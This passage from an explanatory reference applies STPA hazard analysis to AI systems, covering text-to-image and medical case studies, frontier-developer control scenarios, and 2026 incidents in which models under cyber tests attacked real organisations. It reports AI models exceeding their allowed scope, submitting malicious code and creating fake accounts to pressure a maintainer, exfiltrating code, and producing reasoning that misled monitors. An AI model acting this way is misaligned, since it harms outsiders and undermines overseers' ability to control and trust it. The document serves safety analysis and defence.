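The counts do not measure how dangerous each stage is, because the analysts chose which commands to examine. Many of the problems at the first two stages come from people who receive information late or not at all. An analyst who tested only the image model would miss the overworked reviewers. Rismani and colleagues, who used both STPA and FMEA but scored neither, judge that STPA gave them a more structured way to find possible harms and took better account of how a company organises its work.

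Social harms enter the analysis in the first step, as losses. For text-to-image models, the researchers drew up the list from what artists, engineers and reviewers said they valued. It consists of loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Analysts using PHASE consider safety, performance and "sociotechnical" losses, such as loss of privacy or justice, and list no more than ten in total. The later steps are the same as for an aircraft. If the loss is loss of diversity, a hazard is a training dataset without diverse representation, a UCA is a filter that removes too much non-English material, and the scenarios explain why the product team set the filter that way.

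The analysis works only if stakeholders can agree on what counts as a loss. Everyone agrees that an aircraft should not leave the runway, but people disagree about how much a filter may limit creativity. PHASE makes an omitted harm visible so that others can object, but it cannot settle the disagreement.

The other two case studies are medical. One is a Dutch system that uses linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The other is a Canadian research project in which a reinforcement learning agent sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. Neither was in routine use on patients at the time of the analysis.

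The same sepsis software can have different roles in the control structure, depending on the hospital's rules. If doctors are free to ignore an alarm, the alarm is feedback, and the analyst asks why a doctor might misread it. If doctors must act on alarms, the system is a controller above the doctor, and a false alarm is itself an unsafe control action. Analysts using PHASE should therefore assign roles according to how people actually use a system.

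A loss scenario can also involve several teams. For example, a doctor might misdiagnose a baby after a misleading alarm. The training data may have lacked relevant cases because the people who collected it never heard from the people who built the model, and the doctor may not have understood what the alarm meant. A test of the model alone could show acceptable accuracy and miss this combination of causes.

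### What PHASE changes in the search for scenarios

Analysts using PHASE still look for missing feedback, false beliefs and faulty parts. Rismani and colleagues add scenarios in which the system's capabilities change after the safeguards are in place, because someone retrains or updates the model or because people use it for new purposes. They call this class unique to AI. Leveson and Thomas already covered rules that become inadequate when a system changes, so the addition partly just emphasises an existing idea. But retraining a learned model can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change, and those changes would not appear in a list of the engineers' alterations.

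The case studies barely illustrate this class. The seven published scenarios for the insulin pump in operation include a faulty glucose monitor, a badly designed reward and a damaged pump, but none in which the agent's dosing drifts as it continues to learn. The outdated filter settings in the text-to-image study come closer, because they stayed the same when the system's use changed.

PHASE also leaves the difficulty with learned controllers unresolved. For a reinforcement learning agent, it treats the agent's map of its environment as the process model and its reward model as the control algorithm. Most real systems do not divide this neatly. The reward usually shapes the agent during training, and the agent then picks the doses using a learned rule that the analyst cannot read from the reward.

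The guideline is easier to follow where the controller is a person. Its running example is COMPAS, a program that predicts for American courts whether a defendant will reoffend. The unsafe control action (UCA) is that a judge enters incorrect information. In one scenario, the judge misunderstands what data the program needs. In another, the program returns a score without feedback on the quality of the judge's input. The missing feedback explains why the judge's mistake goes uncorrected, but PHASE lists the two scenarios separately. The template calls for two to five scenarios per UCA, but not for an explanation of how they combine.

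The lead author carried out or led all the analyses behind PHASE, and the team piloted the guideline with graduate students. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their three case studies cannot represent all of AI, that none involved a more autonomous AI agent, and that the results depend on the analyst's views. They suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

That would multiply the work, and many of the practitioners interviewed in 2022 were already short of time for risk assessment. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each stage of the text-to-image analysis, which is modest for a product that many people will use. But those hours don't include the eight interviews and the workshop that supplied the information, and few product teams have someone who already knows STPA.

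In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose reducing the work by having a language model draft a modified STPA while people make the decisions at critical steps. For an app that recommends hiking trails, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help list 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Listing the hazards cost less than two dollars, and the researchers then merged them into 50 under human supervision. In one of the resulting loss scenarios, data scientists trust a new version of the app's language model and install it without checking how it works with the trail database.

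## Loss scenarios for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also use those models internally to write code and run experiments. An AI agent that misbehaves inside the company can do harm before any product reaches a customer. The extent of the harm depends on how soon staff notice and who has the power to stop the agent. An STPA of the company therefore has to include its teams, rules and monitoring as well as the model.

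Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that frontier AI developers need a more systematic way to look for risks. All of them have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. The developers say they identify risks through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but they describe no structured method. Researchers have also proposed that developers write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, but these cover only the risks that somebody has thought of. Mylius argues that without a systematic search, nobody can be very confident that no serious risks have been missed.

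### A shutdown that comes too late

Mylius's worked example uses a setting from a safety case that Korbak and colleagues sketched in 2025. A language-model agent runs research experiments inside an AI company and can read valuable code, but nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The loss is the theft of intellectual property, and the hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. A group of developers called the blue team maintains the safeguards and can shut the agent down. The UCA is that the blue team delays the shutdown after the agent has tried to send data out.

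In the loss scenario, the blue team detects the attempt. The agent is working on high-priority research, though, and the company is under pressure from competitors. The team lets the agent finish the work under closer monitoring, and the agent gets the code out. Mylius lists four causal factors:

- The company's goal of rapid research conflicts with its security rules.
- The blue team wrongly believes that extra monitoring is enough to prevent the theft.
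- Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist.
- Decision-makers underestimate the damage from a theft compared with the cost of a delay.

This is unsafe controller behaviour in Thomas's classification, because the feedback was correct and the team still withheld the command. Better detection would therefore not have helped. The belief in extra monitoring gives everyone a respectable reason to keep to the schedule. Correcting that belief would achieve little if research leaders could still refuse the shutdown, and giving security staff the final say would not be enough if they shared the belief. Barrett and colleagues described staff who keep a valuable system running for similar reasons, and Mylius adds the question of who can overrule whom.

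Mylius lists fourteen entities in the control structure, from the blue team to the file store, but leaves out research leaders, although the scenario depends on their resistance. If the analyst added them as a controller, their instruction to carry on would become a possible UCA with its own causes. Mylius does suggest extending the analysis to senior leadership and regulators when a company wants to prepare for serious incidents.

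In the paper's other three scenarios, an agent gets past its safeguards because of a mix of software faults, human error and designers' wrong assumptions. Mylius says the analysis identified factors that would strengthen the safety case. The result is modest, since Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same factors.

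### A developer built from public documents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also deals with a late shutdown, but there the cause is that the company reacts too slowly, whatever its motives. The researchers built a generic developer from safety frameworks, risk reports, regulations and companies' accounts of how they monitor their own agents. The three controllers in the control structure are a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and an AI coding agent. The oversight team and the engineer can both stop the agent, and the agent changes the company's code.

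One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. The researchers highlight an unsafe control action (UCA) in which the oversight team stops an AI instance only after it has produced harmful output. They give two causes. The team may correctly see that it should stop the instance, but the company's decision procedure takes so long that the command no longer helps. Or the warning signal may sit in a queue or get lost before it reaches the team.

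The remedy for a slow procedure is permission to act first and explain later, while the remedy for late feedback is faster monitoring. The public documents suggest that late feedback is a real concern. OpenAI reports a 30-minute delay before its monitoring reviews an agent's work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic describe reviews after a session has ended. Some agents work for hours or a whole day between human checks.

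The researchers also examined the same public record with a related method that looks for gaps in a planned control structure. They found a named officer who can allow a model to be used inside the company before its full audit, but nobody with a matching power to restrict its use. Companies may have such a person without saying so. If they do not, Mylius's problem of too little authority exists before any commercial pressure arises.

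These scenarios are starting points for an investigation. A language model drafted the candidate scenarios for each UCA, and a separate instance grouped them into general types such as "procedural delay". The researchers warn that using a model this way may have influenced which scenarios they considered and does not guarantee full coverage. They also did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice, which would require access to a developer's internal data. The general types resemble the single factors that Leveson and Thomas warn against, so a developer would still have to work out, for example, which approval takes too long and what the agent could do in the meantime.

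### When models under test attacked real systems

Analysts can study several real incidents from 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. In seven runs, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in July 2026, which it summarises in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

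Sorting the causes into Thomas's four classes is this reference's illustration, not a finding of Anthropic or AISI. The testers are controllers because they write the model's instructions, decide what it can access and can stop a run. The model is their controlled process, but it is also a controller of the computers it sends commands to. The testers and the model had different beliefs about the same test.

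| Test | What the testers believed | What the model stated in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | The model had no internet access. | The internet it had reached was a simulation. |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | The same | The target was a real company and part of the exercise. |
| Anthropic, internal research model | The same | The internet was a replica. Late in the run, the model recognised that its target was real and stopped. |
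| AISI, Mythos 5 | The model would use its internet access to download tools for the task. | The people it targeted were simulated. |

One unsafe control action (UCA) is starting a run while the model has unrestricted access to real outside systems. Anthropic's testers did this because of inadequate feedback. They had told the models that there was no internet access, and they received no information to the contrary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests, and adds that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem.

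Such a check would have made no difference at AISI, where the testers had opened the connection on purpose. Their feedback about the network was correct, but they misjudged what the model would do with access to it, so this case falls under unsafe controller behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that the institute had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

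In another UCA, the testers let a run continue while the model is attacking an outsider. Both organisations lacked the same feedback, because neither had monitoring that could catch the behaviour during the run. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then ended every run within an hour. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. It had begun searching its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment.

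Unsafe control execution may have played a part at AISI. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the model to believe wrongly that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended limits. If the testers meant to send a correct prompt, the model received a different instruction from the one they intended. This cannot be the full explanation, because the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

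Unsafe process behaviour would require the model to receive the right instruction and disobey it. The incidents are poor evidence of this because neither organisation had expressly forbidden what the models did. Anthropic later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A clear instruction at the start of a test lasting many hours might therefore have had a limited effect.

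### False belief or bad decision?

The model's own unsafe control action (UCA) is attacking a real outsider's system. In July, Anthropic said this happened mainly because the models falsely believed they were in a simulation, as the prompt had told them, and so treated whatever they found as part of the exercise. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is whether the models reliably act as intended.

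Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the information it received during the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. The feedback was therefore mostly good enough, but the model misread it. This fits well with the part of Thomas's generic controller that covers trusting the wrong input when two conflict. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness in pursuit of the task.

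AISI's replay tested whether correcting the belief would change the behaviour. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of its earlier steps. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They inserted as many as sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

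With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all sixteen, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

If false belief were the whole cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. If engineers corrected an autobrake's stored belief that the aircraft was airborne and it still did not brake, they would next examine its control algorithm, the rule for when to brake. AISI's result likewise points to the model's control algorithm. The models' written reasoning gives some support for this. Among the models that attacked in the replay, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm. In the other runs, the models may have decided to attack without considering whether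 anyone would get hurt.

False belief still matters. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed it was allowed to attack, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. In Anthropic's replay, even Mythos 5 abandoned its original route of attack when one line made it unmistakable that the model had reached the public internet, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Weaker signs that the environment was real had changed the model's statements far more than its actions.

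The replays also cannot cleanly separate belief from decision. A model's answer to a direct question may not match what it relies on during a task, and Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. But comparing a model's answers with its actions under the same edited information is at least a practical test, and the adaptations of STPA to learned models had none.

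Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where the models themselves said that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers suspect that this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its result to mean much.

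Restricting internet access and monitoring runs as they happen would address the testers' unsafe control actions, but not the model's decision-making, which probably needs changes in training. Anthropic reports some progress on the model's behavior. In a simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%.

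### Cost, probabilities and strategic agents

Developers may object that STPA takes too much time for a fast-moving company where few people know the method. Mylius replies that they can start with the losses that worry them most, reuse much of the analysis for other systems, and have language models do part of the work. Someone who works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks to run a trial.

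Mylius's main evidence on how much effort STPA takes is a pilot at Google, which Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects in an online service. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known about these defects from the start. That is a good result for little work, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and one of the two people who reported it helped write the *STPA Handbook*. The pilot also focused on keeping a service running, so Google could compare the defects with past outages, whereas an AI company has few records of agents stealing code.

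The effort required also depends on how much detail the company wants. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* modeled only three controllers because a full model of monitoring, code review and access rules would have been too dense for an exploratory study. A developer would have to include those details because they determine how long a shutdown takes.

STPA does not give probabilities, so it cannot tell a company with fifty loss scenarios and money to address ten which are most likely. Mylius responds that there is little data on frontier AI and that numerical methods can fail for events with no precedent. The study of the generic developer similarly argues that there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate a rate, and that estimates based on public documents would look more reliable than they are. It leaves the ranking to people inside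 a company who can see its incident records.

The 2026 incidents show why such records are useful and why relying on them is risky. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's first search of its own tests found six such runs among 141,006 in which a model could have obtained internet access. The two rates differ enormously because the models, tasks and access differed. A rate from one test setup is a poor guide to another unless the analyst also knows what caused the behaviour, which a loss scenario describes. The company still has to choose its ten, even if it cannot estimate their likelihood. Mylius suggests choosing by the seriousness of the hazard.

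The hardest objection is that an AI may act strategically against the people who control it, which an aircraft's brakes cannot do. STPA partly addresses this, because it assumes the worst case and the *Handbook* tells analysts to ask what an adversary could do at each point in the control loop. Mylius's example starts from an agent that may be working against the company. The study of the generic developer raises the problem for another method it used, which assumes that people and systems are doing their best, but not for STPA.

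An analyst can only ask about the connections in the diagram, and a capable agent may find others. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used. A diagram that showed each run as independent would have had no arrow between them. Analysts could add one after the incident, but to include it beforehand, someone would have had to imagine that one run could affect another this way.

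Feedback is also harder to trust when the controlled process helps to produce it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its incidents, so the model would have misled the monitors unintentionally. Its live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they occur, caught the behaviour reliably. An analyst who expects a strategic agent should therefore check whether the agent can influence the information carried by each feedback arrow, and look for at least one arrow it cannot influence.
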